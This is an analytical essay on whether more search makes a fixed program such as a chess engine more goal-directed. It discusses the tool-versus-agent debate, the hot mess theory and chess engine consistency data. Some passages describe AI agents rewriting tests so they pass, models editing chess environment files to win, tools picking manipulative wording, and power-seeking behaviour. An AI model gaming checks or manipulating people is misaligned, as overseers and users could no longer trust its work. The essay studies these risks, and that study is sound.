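Shannon's perfect player has fully consistent judgments and an exploitability of zero, but it still outputs one legal chess move at a time. The position s doesn't include the computer, the room or the person who started the program. If that person gets up in the middle of the game to pull the plug, s stays the same, so the program's move does too. Further computation can't change this, because it only gives a better answer to which move is best in s. The program does affect the world off the board, for instance by using electricity, but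 it doesn't compare moves by those effects.

In a won position, every move that keeps the win has the value +1, so the program doesn't favor checkmate now over checkmate eighty moves later. It will eventually win, because it never gives up the win and the game can't last forever, but it may take many more moves than it needs. In a drawn position against a beginner, it doesn't favor moves that set traps. A programmer could add a bonus for quick wins or a model of the beginner's likely mistakes, but that would change the objective or the model.

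### What the argument assumes

The argument relies on a fixed set of actions, a fixed model of their consequences, a fixed objective and no memory between games.

A chess program chooses from a list of legal moves. In MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* (2007), the philosopher Daniel Dennett says that deciding whether to draw or resign is the one decision that opens the "hermetically sealed world of chess" to ordinary life. People agree to draws partly because they get bored or have better things to do. Unless its handlers decide for it, a program can only imitate such decisions, for example by resigning when its score falls below a set level.

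The action list matters only in combination with the model. Suppose a programmer gives a chess program a command that cuts the power to the opponent's computer. If the model doesn't include what the command does, the search can't score it. If the programmer also adds to the model that the opponent then forfeits, a one-ply search will choose the command on the first move. Even unlimited search over the rules of chess alone could not find it.

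The objective is just as easy to replace. Reversing the signs of the results makes the same search play perfectly to lose, and giving longer games higher scores makes it prolong them.

Memory would matter if the objective covered more than one game. A tournament player might lose on purpose to meet weaker opponents in the next round. The chess program can't find that plan, because it calculates nothing beyond the current game.

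### Tools and services

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied a similar picture to AI in general while criticising the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the risks of advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces this part of the critique. The main example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow the route, ignore it or change the settings. Karnofsky put the chess engine Rybka in the same class.

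Karnofsky described two kinds of program that begin by calculating which action would maximise a given parameter, based on existing data. An *agent* then carries out the action, while a *tool* shows the user the action, its probable results and other actions that score well. IBM's Watson, which competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could work as an agent by speaking its answer or as a tool by listing its top candidates with their scores. The calculation uses only existing data, so if more data would help, a tool recommends collecting them and explains why. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the calculation from the action in most or all modern software, and that a tool would have no reason to trick anyone.

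Whether a program is a tool or an agent is separate from how wide its scope is. A chess engine that enters its own moves on a website is an agent in Karnofsky's sense, although it can only play chess. In analysis mode, the same engine runs the same search as a tool. A planner with a detailed model of a company and its staff would also be a tool if it only printed its plans, but those plans could involve anything in the model. The chess argument is about what a program can plan, and stopping the program from carrying out its plans limits only what it does by itself.

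A commenter on the post found an ambiguity in the calculation. To score an action, the program has to predict an outcome, and it could predict what happens if people carry out the action or what happens if the program displays it:

$$\max_a \mathbb{E}[P \mid \text{people carry out } a] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_a \mathbb{E}[P \mid \text{the program displays } a]$$

Suppose plan X is worth 10 and 20% of users would accept it, while plan Y is worth 6 and 90% would accept it. A rejected plan is worth nothing. If the program scores each plan as though users will carry it out, it recommends X, by 10 to 6. If it scores the effect of displaying the plan, it recommends Y, by 5.4 to 2. If it could also vary the wording, it would favour wording that raised the acceptance rate. A program that only displays text could therefore select text that manipulates its readers, provided its model includes them.

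In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) makes the same distinction and recommends that advisory systems score a plan on the assumption that the client carries it out. Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, wanted to replace the image of a single superintelligent agent with that of a large collection of services, each performing a bounded task such as translating a text or criticising a plan.

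Drexler treats a translation system as a fixed function from one piece of text to another. More knowledge and reasoning improve the translation, but they don't add an outcome for the system to pursue afterwards. Drexler also points out that a program that never acts satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and so does one that acts only once, since a single choice can't conflict with any other. A system at any level of intelligence can therefore be perfectly rational in this sense without having any plans for the world.

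Unlike chess, translation benefits from knowledge of almost everything. A good translator of novels and chemistry textbooks has to know about people, history and molecules. Drexler cites a Google system that trained on tens of millions of sentence pairs. A version for 12 language pairs used no more parameters than a version for a single pair, and it represented sentences with the same meaning in similar ways across languages. The system only translated, even though its knowledge had no clear boundary.

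Drexler goes further and argues that strong optimisation can make a system narrower. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers, and a developer who wants to save computation will remove abilities that the task doesn't need. But this argument applies to design and training, because giving a finished program more time to search doesn't remove any of its abilities.

### What "it wants to win" predicts

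People who play against a strong chess engine find it natural to say that it wants their queen. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, explained why this works. An opponent could try to predict a chess computer's move from the physics of its circuits, but that would be hopelessly laborious. The opponent could also try to predict it from the program's instructions, but by 1971 the best programs were too complex for even their designers to do this. The opponent's best hope was to assume that the computer had certain goals and information, and then work out the most rational move. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*.

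To predict a chess computer's moves from the intentional stance, its opponent has to specify the computer's goals, such as checkmate and winning pieces, its constraints, such as the rules, and the information it has. Dennett called these predictions precarious, because a wrong guess about any of these or a flaw in the program can make them wrong. Still, they came true often enough to be useful. The opponent's calculation would be the same whether or not the computer really had desires.

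In this account, attributing a goal to a chess engine is justified because it helps predict the engine's moves, and that justification doesn't extend beyond chess. "It picks moves that win under the rules" and "it wants to win by any means" predict the same moves but different responses to someone trying to unplug the engine. The engine carries on as before, which counts against the second description. Predicting any other response would require assuming that the engine has information about the plug, which it doesn't. Dennett described the chess computer's rationality as "pinched and artificial" because the computer, unlike any person or animal, is only a machine for playing chess.

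Within chess, more search should usually make the intentional stance more accurate, because the stance assumes a nearly optimal player and a stronger engine departs from optimal play less often. A weak player may be unable to find the best move, and so can't predict the engine's next one, but can predict who will win with more confidence as the engine searches more. In this sense, more search makes the engine more goal-directed, but only toward the goal its programmers gave it.

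Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, suggests that the word "goal" causes some of the confusion, since it covers both the drives of evolved creatures, which persist across contexts, and the narrow targets of programs. Drexler's essay *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026) traces the difference to selection. Evolution removed animals that didn't keep themselves alive, whereas training keeps the parameters that do best on a task. Drexler notes that a system trained to win a game hasn't learned to want to play often, or at all.

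### Pressure to turn tools into agents

Critics of the tool idea mostly accept that a narrow planner is possible but doubt that people will settle for one. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* begins with the drawbacks of keeping a person involved. If human checking takes up half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of engines, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the engine to catch blunders, but later they mainly picked from its suggestions. By around 2007, according to Gwern, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

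Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to gather and which computations to run. An agent can always choose to only answer questions. With enough data to learn when that is best, it should match any tool, and it should do better wherever acting helps.

Some of the actions Gwern has in mind happen inside a computation, such as a network's choice of which part of an image to process more carefully. By that standard, a Monte Carlo tree search already acts whenever it picks the next position to examine, but this gives it no options outside the game. Gwern also gives good reasons to expect people to build and train agents that act in the outside world, but these agents would be new programs.

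*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that AI companies want agents because their customers do, and that systems tend to become more driven as companies train them to be more effective. This increase in drive also comes from changes to the weights.

*Tools want to become agents* offers an argument that could apply to a fixed program. A tool searches for the best plan that its controller has the resources to carry out. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be better at many jobs than anything else the controller has, so the best plan may give the tool a much larger role. The argument requires the tool's model to include the tool as something that plans can use. Chess engines and Google Maps lack such a model, because the rules of chess don't mention the computer and the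 road network doesn't contain Google Maps.

Gwern would object that no hard boundary separates an algorithm from its environment. Drivers follow the routes Google Maps recommends, which changes the traffic it reports, sometimes harmfully. But if the planner treats traffic as fixed when it scores routes, it isn't choosing them in order to change the traffic. It would do that if its programmers gave it a model of how drivers respond and an objective that covered traffic as a whole.

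The chess program is narrow because its model is narrow. Search itself does not impose that limit, since AIXI also searches and has a far wider scope. Search also does not protect against a bad objective. One commenter on Karnofsky's critique describes a tool as a procedure that receives a new set of utilities with each run and returns the highest-scoring option. Such a procedure has no aim of its own, so it will optimize for any aim a user supplies, and a few lines of code can carry out the option it returns.

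### When the model covers text, code and people

Chess programmers write the rules into the model themselves, so they know what it leaves out. But a language model learns from text about nearly everything, and each of the four assumptions looks different when such a model works as an agent.

| Assumption | Chess program | Language-model agent with a command line |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed actions | Legal moves | Any text, including commands and messages to people |
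| Fixed model | The rules of chess | Learned patterns covering code, computers and people |
| Fixed objective | The result of the game | Instructions in words, habits from training and sometimes a scorer |
| No memory | Nothing carries over between games | Files and notes can carry over between tasks |

Formally, the agent's set of actions is still fixed, because it builds every text from the same vocabulary. But the effect of a text depends on what receives it. A command that deletes a folder when run in a command window does nothing on a printed page. Connecting the agent to another program can therefore widen its effects without changing its weights.

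Drexler argues that a system's outputs can't contain information that was missing from its inputs in both training and use, since even a good reasoner couldn't derive a Wikipedia article from a wordless knowledge of physics. This is a strong guarantee for the chess program, but a much weaker one for a model trained on Wikipedia, which includes articles on computer security and power supplies.

The objective is also harder to separate from the model when the model is learned from human writing, which is full of people's wishes, than when it consists of the rules of chess. In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler acknowledges that language models learn how people think when they pursue power or try to stay alive, and that some contexts can bring these patterns out. He calls this mimicry and considers it easier to correct than an animal's drives because it depends on context. That may be true, but a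 model that can predict what an ambitious person would do next already has much of what it needs to act the same way.

For such a system, constant scope is less reassuring than it is in chess, because a search usually reaches only a small part of its scope. Suppose an agent must get a faulty program to pass its tests and has 20 options at each step. Repairing the program takes three steps, while rewriting the tests so that they always pass takes five. There are 8,000 three-step plans and 3.2 million five-step plans. A search that examines 10,000 plans, shortest first, will cover every three-step plan but no five-step ones. A search that examines a thousand times as many will cover both, and will find a way to cheat that was already within its scope. Whether the agent cheats depends on how its objective ranks the two plans. Real models try likely steps first instead of every combination, but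 a larger search can still reach new kinds of plan. For example, a reasoning model that can edit the files of a chess environment has ways to win that no chess engine can represent, and some models have used them.

In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler argues only that some ways of building highly capable systems keep them bounded, which is enough to refute the claim that all such systems must become dangerous agents. He doesn't deny that capable systems can pursue goals or that people can assemble services into agents. The perfect chess player is a very narrow example of a bounded system, and it doesn't show whether the systems that companies want to build will resemble it.

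### What this view predicts

If this view is right, giving a fixed program more search should make it stronger and more consistent within its task without widening its scope. A chess engine given a thousand times longer per move should contradict itself less often, but it should still do nothing to avoid being unplugged. A language-model agent with a larger budget may do things it never did with a small one, but its model should already have been able to represent them. The same model should therefore be able to explain the steps on a small budget when asked about them directly. If a system starts acting on facts it previously could not represent, the cause should be a change in its weights, tools, inputs or memory.

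The prediction about consistency is less certain than the one about scope, because the thought experiment guarantees consistency only when the search reaches the end of every line.

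## The view that greater intelligence brings less coherence

In a 2023 essay, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher then at Google Brain, proposed that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. He called this the *hot mess theory*. It contradicts both of the views so far, which expect a stronger program to be at least as consistent as a weaker one. People seem to be the smartest creatures on Earth, yet their goals conflict and change, and they often sabotage themselves. When the language models of the time misbehaved, they did something ill-conceived, and a small change in the prompt's wording could make them do something else. Their misbehaviour almost never came from pursuing a clear goal other than their instructions.

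Sohl-Dickstein argued against the fear that a superintelligent machine would relentlessly pursue a slightly wrong goal. Such a machine would have to be far more coherent than any person or institution. If the theory is right, failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents.

### The survey

Neither intelligence nor coherence has an accepted measure, so Sohl-Dickstein asked for people's judgments. Fourteen acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both took part. Four of them wrote lists of machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, with 60 entries in all. Five people, including the one who had listed the organisms, sorted the entries by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. Nobody knew the hypothesis, and Sohl-Dickstein shuffled the entries for each person.

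He told the people sorting by intelligence to consider an entity's capability and to ignore, as far as they could, how effectively the entity used it. He asked the people sorting by coherence one question in three phrasings: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from being a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

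Sohl-Dickstein then averaged the ranks. Among living creatures, institutions and machine learning models alike, the entries that one group considered more intelligent tended to be those the other group considered less coherent. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, by a forum writer named Jakub, describes the correlation as strong for creatures and machine learning systems and moderate for institutions.

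In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, Gwern, who argued that tools will give way to agents, suggested that AlphaGo may be less coherent than a linear classifier. AlphaGo is the DeepMind game program that preceded AlphaGo Zero, and the linear classifier is a very simple program that sorts small pictures into ten categories.

That ranking would be odd if coherence meant pursuing a goal. Assuming that AlphaGo is trying to win its game of Go predicts its moves very well, while the classifier only labels pictures. Another commenter questioned whether even a single ant is coherent, since a misplaced scent trail may make it walk in circles.

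Comparisons between categories were especially unreliable. Only two of the five raters considered GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, more intelligent than an oak tree. At least one rater put every organisation above every individual person, reasoning that organisations are made of people. Within categories, raters mostly agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein thought the overall pattern was strong enough to hold despite the disagreement, but admitted that the disagreement cast doubt on what the raters were measuring. He called the survey a pilot and its results suggestive.

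For institutions, the way people make lists could produce the pattern even if intelligence and coherence were unrelated. Suppose each institution scores 1, 2 or 3 on both, all nine combinations are equally common, and people have heard only of institutions whose scores add up to at least 4. An institution with an intelligence of 1 then needs a coherence of 3 to get on the list, one with an intelligence of 2 needs at least 2, and one with an intelligence of 3 can have any coherence. Average coherence on the list therefore falls from 3 to 2.5 to 2 as intelligence rises. The commenter who raised this problem did not think it explained the result for animals and plants.

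### Is a single objective too strict a demand?

Sohl-Dickstein also gave a theoretical reason to expect the pattern. Requiring a system to act only to pursue one well-defined goal severely restricts its behaviour. A more intelligent system is usually more complex, so it has more behaviour to restrict.

Suppose a system has two actions available in every situation, and only one serves a given goal. With 20 situations, the system could behave in about a million ways, only one of which serves the goal throughout. With 30 situations, the fraction is about one in a billion. Accepting any of a thousand goals increases this fraction by a factor of a thousand at most. But if anything can count as a goal, every pattern of behaviour serves one, as Shah pointed out about utility functions. The argument therefore works only with some limit on what counts as a goal.

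Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), including Sohl-Dickstein, state the argument more strongly in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper that mainly reports experiments on language models. They describe a language model as a dynamical system, a rule that carries each state to the next. Among all such systems, they write, those that optimise a fixed loss have *measure zero*. A system picked at random therefore has no chance of being one, just as a dart has no chance of landing exactly on a line with no width. As a model gains abilities, it has more possible states and actions, so it becomes harder to ensure that it optimises a fixed loss. They conclude that AI systems won't act as optimisers unless developers put considerable effort into making them do so.

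Training a system on a clear objective may not be enough to make it coherent. Sohl-Dickstein points out that people mostly use trained models in situations where the training objective no longer applies. Reinforcement learning often doesn't have a fixed objective, because it uses out-of-date experience and trains several interacting networks at once.

The measure-zero argument proves less than it seems. A system that serves its goal in 999 situations out of 1,000 isn't an exact optimiser, but most people would still call it goal-directed. Also, nobody picks systems at random. A chess program can face more positions than anyone could list, yet one instruction, to play the move with the best score, covers all of them. The argument is more plausible for trained networks, which usually have no such instruction, although training isn't a random draw either.

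The point about growing complexity doesn't apply to a chess program, because added search doesn't give it any new moves or positions. It could apply to a language-model agent, which takes more steps when it has a larger budget and gets into situations it would otherwise never have reached.

### What the raters may have been judging

Several people in the LessWrong discussion suspected that the raters had scored how simple each thing is to describe. One commenter imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. A thirsty oak won't pull the lever, but a rat might well learn to, and so would behave much more as if it wanted water. But a complete description of an oak's behaviour is shorter than one of a rat's, so the oak seems more coherent.

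Another commenter objected to Sohl-Dickstein's use of a thermostat as an example of something unintelligent but extremely coherent. A thermostat seems to pursue a steady temperature only in the narrow conditions it was built for. If goal-directedness means that a goal explains behaviour across varied situations, a thermostat has little of it, and an oak tree doesn't have much more.

Sohl-Dickstein had raised a similar worry. Crows may be as coherent as sea anemones but look less so, because people understand fewer of a crow's actions, and sensible actions that nobody understands look incoherent. This would also explain why the raters disagreed, since a coherence score would then depend partly on how well the rater knows the entity.

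A related reply is that intelligent things operate in more varied surroundings, so their behaviour looks less uniform even if they pursue their goals just as steadily. Gwern doubted that surroundings were the cause, since amoebas live everywhere people do and in many places people don't, and thermostats work in both deep-sea vents and space probes. Gwern thought that the behaviour itself varies, and that people behave in complicated ways because it gives them power over their surroundings.

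Variety of behaviour could still produce the survey's result. A system with more options has more ways to choose badly, and its mistakes look like disarray instead of inability. A person who leaves a window open on a cold day with the heating on seems to be working against themselves, but a thermostat heating the same room doesn't, because it can't close the window. By this reasoning, a creature that gained the ability to close windows would look less coherent once it forgot to close one.

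To separate this effect from a real loss of coherence, researchers would have to hold the options and situations fixed while the system became more capable. That wasn't possible with the ants and corporations in the survey, but it is easy with a chess engine, because researchers can give it the same positions with different amounts of time.

### Power and selection

Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that a less coherent system might still be better at getting what it is after. He suggested that its effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently:

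$$\text{effective capability} \approx \text{total capability} \times \text{coherent fraction}$$

A system with a total capability of 10 and a coherent fraction of 0.9 has an effective capability of 9. If its total capability rises to 100 while the coherent fraction falls to 0.3, its effective capability more than triples, to 30, even though the system is much less coherent.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, used the same product in his reply and called it general competence. He argued that the usual case for AI risk still works if "general competence" replaces "intelligence" throughout. Developers train systems to do useful work, so they select for general competence, and less coherent systems will struggle to compete in the market and perhaps in training. He also rejected the claim that most work on AI risk assumes very coherent machines, and said he was planning for AI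 systems that would be about as much of a hot mess as people, at least at first.

Kokotajlo's argument about selection is convincing when two systems are equally capable, because the more coherent one will do better work. But selecting for the product doesn't guarantee that coherence rises. In the example above, a developer who wanted results would choose the messier system. Selection also happens before anyone gives the finished program more time, so it can't show what added search does.

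Gwern disputed the inference from incoherence to safety. On Gwern's reading, the argument assumes that a more powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent. This is false. People may be far less coherent than amoebas, but they kill amoebas when they pour bleach down a drain. AlphaGo may be less coherent than a picture classifier, but it still easily beats weaker players at Go. The raters ranked the US Congress near the bottom for coherence, but they are still subject to its laws.

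An argument for safety would therefore have to show that incoherence grows fast enough to offset the growth in power. Gwern saw no way to measure this, and suspected that existing estimates of a system's power already allow for its incoherence. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a criticism of the 2026 experiments, says Gwern's comment is enough to refute the original essay. It also objects that Hägele and colleagues present the survey again as separate evidence.

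Gwern's reconstruction is somewhat unfair, because Sohl-Dickstein never claimed that an incoherent AI would be harmless. He expected accidents but thought they were less likely to threaten humanity's survival than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Gwern's examples show that accidents and side effects can also be disastrous for the weaker party. They don't show that Congress or AlphaGo is coherent, so they aren't evidence against the hot mess theory itself.

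*Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* comes closer to challenging this view. Jakub argues that if Congress suddenly had the power to achieve almost anything, it would still gather resources and protect itself, because those steps help with nearly any goal. Moderate coherence might therefore be enough to produce the behaviour that worries people. The notes also quote Lauro Langosco, who suggests asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings. People are inconsistent, yet they build roads and helicopters, which would hardly appear by accident.

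### Relative and absolute coherence

In a later online discussion of the theory, one participant suggested that the two sides meant different things by "coherence". *Relative coherence* is how well a system's parts work together compared with how well they could after small rearrangements. *Absolute coherence* is how much the system can coordinate at all.

A company with eight employees might have almost no duplicated work, because everyone knows what everyone else is doing. After it grows to 80,000, two departments may unknowingly build the same product while a third tries to shut both down. Some made-up figures for useful work show how the two measures can move apart:

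| | Work possible with the same parts | Work actually done | Relative coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with 8 employees | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Company with 80,000 employees | 50,000 | 20,000 | 40% |

The large company wastes more than half of its capacity, yet it can carry out projects that the small one couldn't attempt. Its absolute coherence is much higher, even though its relative coherence is lower. Similarly, a student who memorises a chapter of theorems without connecting them to anything else may be able to solve more problems while using a smaller share of what they know.

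The phrase "hot mess of self-undermining behavior" encourages raters to judge relative coherence. Sohl-Dickstein's proposed measure for future studies, the fraction of an organisation's time or money that goes to activities unrelated to its mission, also captures relative coherence. Kokotajlo's market and Gwern's contests between strong and weak agents instead reward absolute coherence. Institutions can therefore become messier as they grow and also become able to carry out longer and more complicated plans.

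A real disagreement remains over whether relative coherence falls as AI systems improve, and the survey is only weak evidence on this question. The distinction also doesn't settle whether a well-coordinated system has a single goal. A person can manage a career, a family and a garden without conflict between them, yet have no single purpose that explains all three. Two of the survey's phrasings refer to a single utility function or set of goals, so a rater could reasonably have given this person a low score for coherence and a high score for not being a hot mess.

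Whether a fixed engine becomes less coherent with more search depends on whether computing time counts as one of its parts. Perfect play stays the same when the engine gets more time, so an engine that plays closer to perfectly wastes fewer of its chances on the board. But if it gets a thousand times as much computing time and spends most of it on lines that never affect its choice, it uses its time less efficiently than before, even though its moves have improved.

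## Whether deeper search makes an engine's judgments more stable and consistent

The oldest way to measure what an engine gains from more computing time is to play it against a copy of itself that searches less. Both copies have the same code and evaluation, so any difference in results comes from the added search.

### Diminishing returns in playing strength

Chess programmers express such differences in *Elo* points. A player who is d points stronger should score, counting a draw as half a win,

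$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

of the available points. A lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64%, and a lead of 200 predicts 76%.

In the early 1980s Ken Thompson matched versions of the chess machine Belle that differed by one ply. Each extra ply added more than 200 rating points, and the gain hardly seemed to shrink with depth, but the matches were only 20 games long, too short to show whether it was shrinking. For *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, Heinz (2000) therefore ran 17,150 games with Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time. In 2,500 of them, two identical copies played each other to check that the openings were fair. In the rest, one copy searched a ply deeper than the other, at depths from 5 to 12 plies.

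Heinz later extended every match to 3,000 games. The table shows the final results as given in Haworth's 2003 note *Self-Play*, which reanalysed them.

| Depths in plies | Deeper copy wins | Draws | Deeper copy loses | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 47.8% | 41.2% | 11.1% | 134 |
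| 10 against 9 | 41.7% | 48.4% | 9.9% | 115 |
| 11 against 10 | 37.5% | 50.8% | 11.7% | 92 |
| 12 against 11 | 35.3% | 53.1% | 11.6% | 84 |

As both copies search deeper, the copy with the extra ply wins less often and draws more often, but it still loses about one game in nine. Haworth found the overall decline in its score statistically secure but could not explain why the losses stay level. The rise in draws makes sense if best play leads to a draw and both copies are getting closer to best play. The steady losses are harder to explain this way, because if the extra ply were simply removing mistakes, the deeper copy should lose less often as depth increases.

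Some researchers measure the gain per doubling of computation instead of per ply. Heinz's survey of earlier experiments lists gains per doubling of 156 points for the program TechMate in 1988 and 109 points for Zugzwang in 1994. *The New Chess World Champion*, an article from about 2015, reports that the usual estimate had fallen from 50 points to about 30 over the previous decade. Fritz's results fit this decline. If each ply takes about 5.5 times as much computation as the last, as it would with 30 legal moves and ideal pruning, Fritz gained about 69 points per doubling at 7 plies and 34 at 12. In a forum post, *Elo Increase per Doubling*, Hair fitted curves to results from two other engines and found that each time the depth doubled, the gain shrank by about 40% for one engine and 46% for the other.

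A thousand times the computation is about ten doublings. At 30 points per doubling, the engine would gain 300 points and score about 85% against itself with the original amount of computation. It would probably gain somewhat less, because later doublings add less than earlier ones.

### How often a deeper search changes the chosen move

An engine could win more games while its judgments stayed as erratic as before. Researchers can test whether its judgments become more stable by using *iterative deepening*, the way chess programs normally search. The program completes a search to one ply, then starts again and searches to two, then three, until its time runs out. One long search therefore shows which move the program would have played at each depth.

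In 1997 Hyatt and Newborn ran an experiment they called "go deep". They had Hyatt's program Crafty search 347 positions to 14 plies and noted every depth at which its preferred move changed. Heinz (1999) repeated the experiment with another program, DarkThought, on 343 of the positions. At depths of 11 to 14 plies, both programs still changed their preferred move in about 16% of searches. Between 30% and 50% of these changes were to moves the program had not preferred at any earlier depth.

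In many of the other changes, the program went back to a move it had recently chosen. When two moves have nearly equal scores, a program may choose one at even depths and the other at odd depths, depending on which player makes the last move of each line. This became less common as pieces left the board. Heinz's *Experimental Results for the Remaining Positions*, which covers late middlegames and endgames, shows DarkThought changing its move in 38% of positions at 2 plies and 13% at 14. His *Experimental Results for the Opening Positions* shows Crafty still changing its move in about 20% of opening positions at 14 plies.

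Hyatt, Newborn and Heinz were surprised that the overall rate seemed to have stopped falling. DarkThought's rate dropped to 13.7% at 14 plies, but it was about 15% when Heinz later ran the program to 16 plies. With only 343 positions, the standard error of a 16% rate is about two percentage points, so a slow decline would have been hard to see.

Steenhuisen (2005) ran Crafty to 20 plies on positions from the earlier experiments, and to 18 plies on a set of 4,500 opening positions. The chance of a new best move fell exponentially with depth, and it fell faster in positions closer to the end of the game. The apparent plateau in the earlier experiments was therefore probably an effect of small samples and limited depth.

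An exponential fall sounds fast, but the cost of search also rises exponentially with depth. If each ply multiplies the number of positions by b and the chance of a change by r, which is less than 1, then the chance of a change p and the number of positions N obey

$$p \propto N^{-\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\log(1/r)}{\log b}$$

This is a *power law*, meaning that every doubling of the computation divides the chance of a change by the same factor. If, for illustration, each extra ply multiplied the computation by five and removed a tenth of the remaining changes, halving their rate would take more than six extra plies, or about 40,000 times the computation.

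When a deeper search changes the program's move, it shows that the shallower search had not settled the question. The change isn't a contradiction, since the program had less information at the earlier depth, and it may do no harm if the two moves are equally good. A modern engine's scores can also change a lot with depth. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) used Stockfish 17.1 to evaluate the starting positions of Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row. At a depth of 10 plies, some positions seemed to give White a large advantage. The highest scores fell to about 1.16 pawns at 15 plies, 0.81 at 30 and 0.79 at 40, and none of the top three positions at 10 plies was still in the top three at 20 or beyond. The average score across all the positions hardly changed.

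Part of this shrinkage comes from selecting the most extreme estimates. The highest of 960 noisy estimates is likely to be too high, so a better estimate will usually be lower. The shallow search was fairly reliable for typical positions but not for those with extreme estimates.

### The horizon effect and fortresses

An engine can make a particularly persistent mistake when something important happens just beyond the last ply it examines. Suppose its bishop is trapped and the opponent will capture it on the sixth ply. The engine can delay the capture by two plies if it first sacrifices a pawn to create a threat the opponent must answer. With Shannon's values of 3 for a bishop and 1 for a pawn, the scores are as follows.

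| Search depth | Score if it lets the bishop go | Score if it gives up the pawn first |
|---|---|---|
| 6 plies | −3 | −1 |
| 8 plies | −3 | −4 |

At 6 plies the engine gives up the pawn because doing so delays the loss of the bishop beyond the search depth, an error programmers call the *horizon effect*. At 8 plies the search shows that it would lose both. Searching deeper fixes any particular case, but if the engine has another delaying move, it can push the loss past the new depth too. Engines reduce the problem by continuing to search captures and other forcing moves beyond the nominal depth until the position is quiet enough to evaluate.

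More search helps much less with a *fortress*, a position in which the weaker side can't be dislodged. In a well-known example, White has a king, a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board against a lone king. The game is a draw if the bishop can't control the square where the pawn would promote and the black king has reached that corner. Shannon's piece values put White 4 points ahead. White can avoid losing material for a long time, so a search that uses those values returns +4 at a depth of 10 plies or 40. The score drops to zero only when the search is deep enough to reach the rule that ends the game after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. That can take 100 plies, and White can restart the count by pushing the pawn.

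Programmers can give an engine tables of solved endgames, which cover this position and all others with up to seven pieces. The tables don't help with fortresses that have more pieces, such as a board divided by a locked chain of pawns. An engine that doesn't detect such a fortress keeps the same move and nearly the same score as it searches deeper, so its judgment is stable and consistent but wrong. In the horizon example, the judgment was unstable because deeper search was correcting it.

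### Testing an engine for contradictions

Nobody can say whether a strong engine's score for an ordinary middlegame position is correct, but anyone can check whether two of its scores contradict each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, did this with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. They used four rules:

- *Forced moves*: if a player has only one legal move, the position has the same value before and after it.
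- *Board transformations*: without pawns or castling rights, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change a position's value.
- *Position mirroring*: if White and Black swap places in every respect, the value for the player to move stays the same.
- *Recommended moves*: a position's value should stay nearly the same after the engine's own best move.

Leela scores a position from −1, a certain loss, to 1, a certain win. A gap of 0.5 between two scores that should match is the difference between a certain win and an even chance of a win or a draw. The researchers gave Leela 400 nodes per position, already enough for superhuman play. They took 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games and generated 200,000 positions without pawns for the board transformations.

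| Rule | Positions | Gap above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Leela is consistent most of the time, and some small gaps after recommended moves are reasonable because the outcome becomes less uncertain as the game goes on. But the gap was above 0.5 in 0.03% of the 400,000 positions, or about 120. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because White could now force checkmate.

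To find out how much added search helps, Fluri and colleagues repeated the test of recommended moves with the same network but different numbers of nodes.

| Nodes per position | Gap above 0.05 | Above 0.1 | Above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% |

Going from 400 nodes to 3,200, eight times as many, cut the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the gap. On a graph with logarithmic scales, failures fell in nearly a straight line as nodes increased, which again means a power law. If F is the failure rate and eight times the nodes divide it by r, then

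$$F(N)\propto N^{-\alpha},\qquad 8^{\alpha}=r,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\ln r}{\ln 8}$$

For r = 3, α is 0.53, and for r = 6.6 it is 0.91. To divide the failures by 100, the number of nodes has to grow by a factor m for which m^α = 100, so

$$m=100^{1/\alpha}$$

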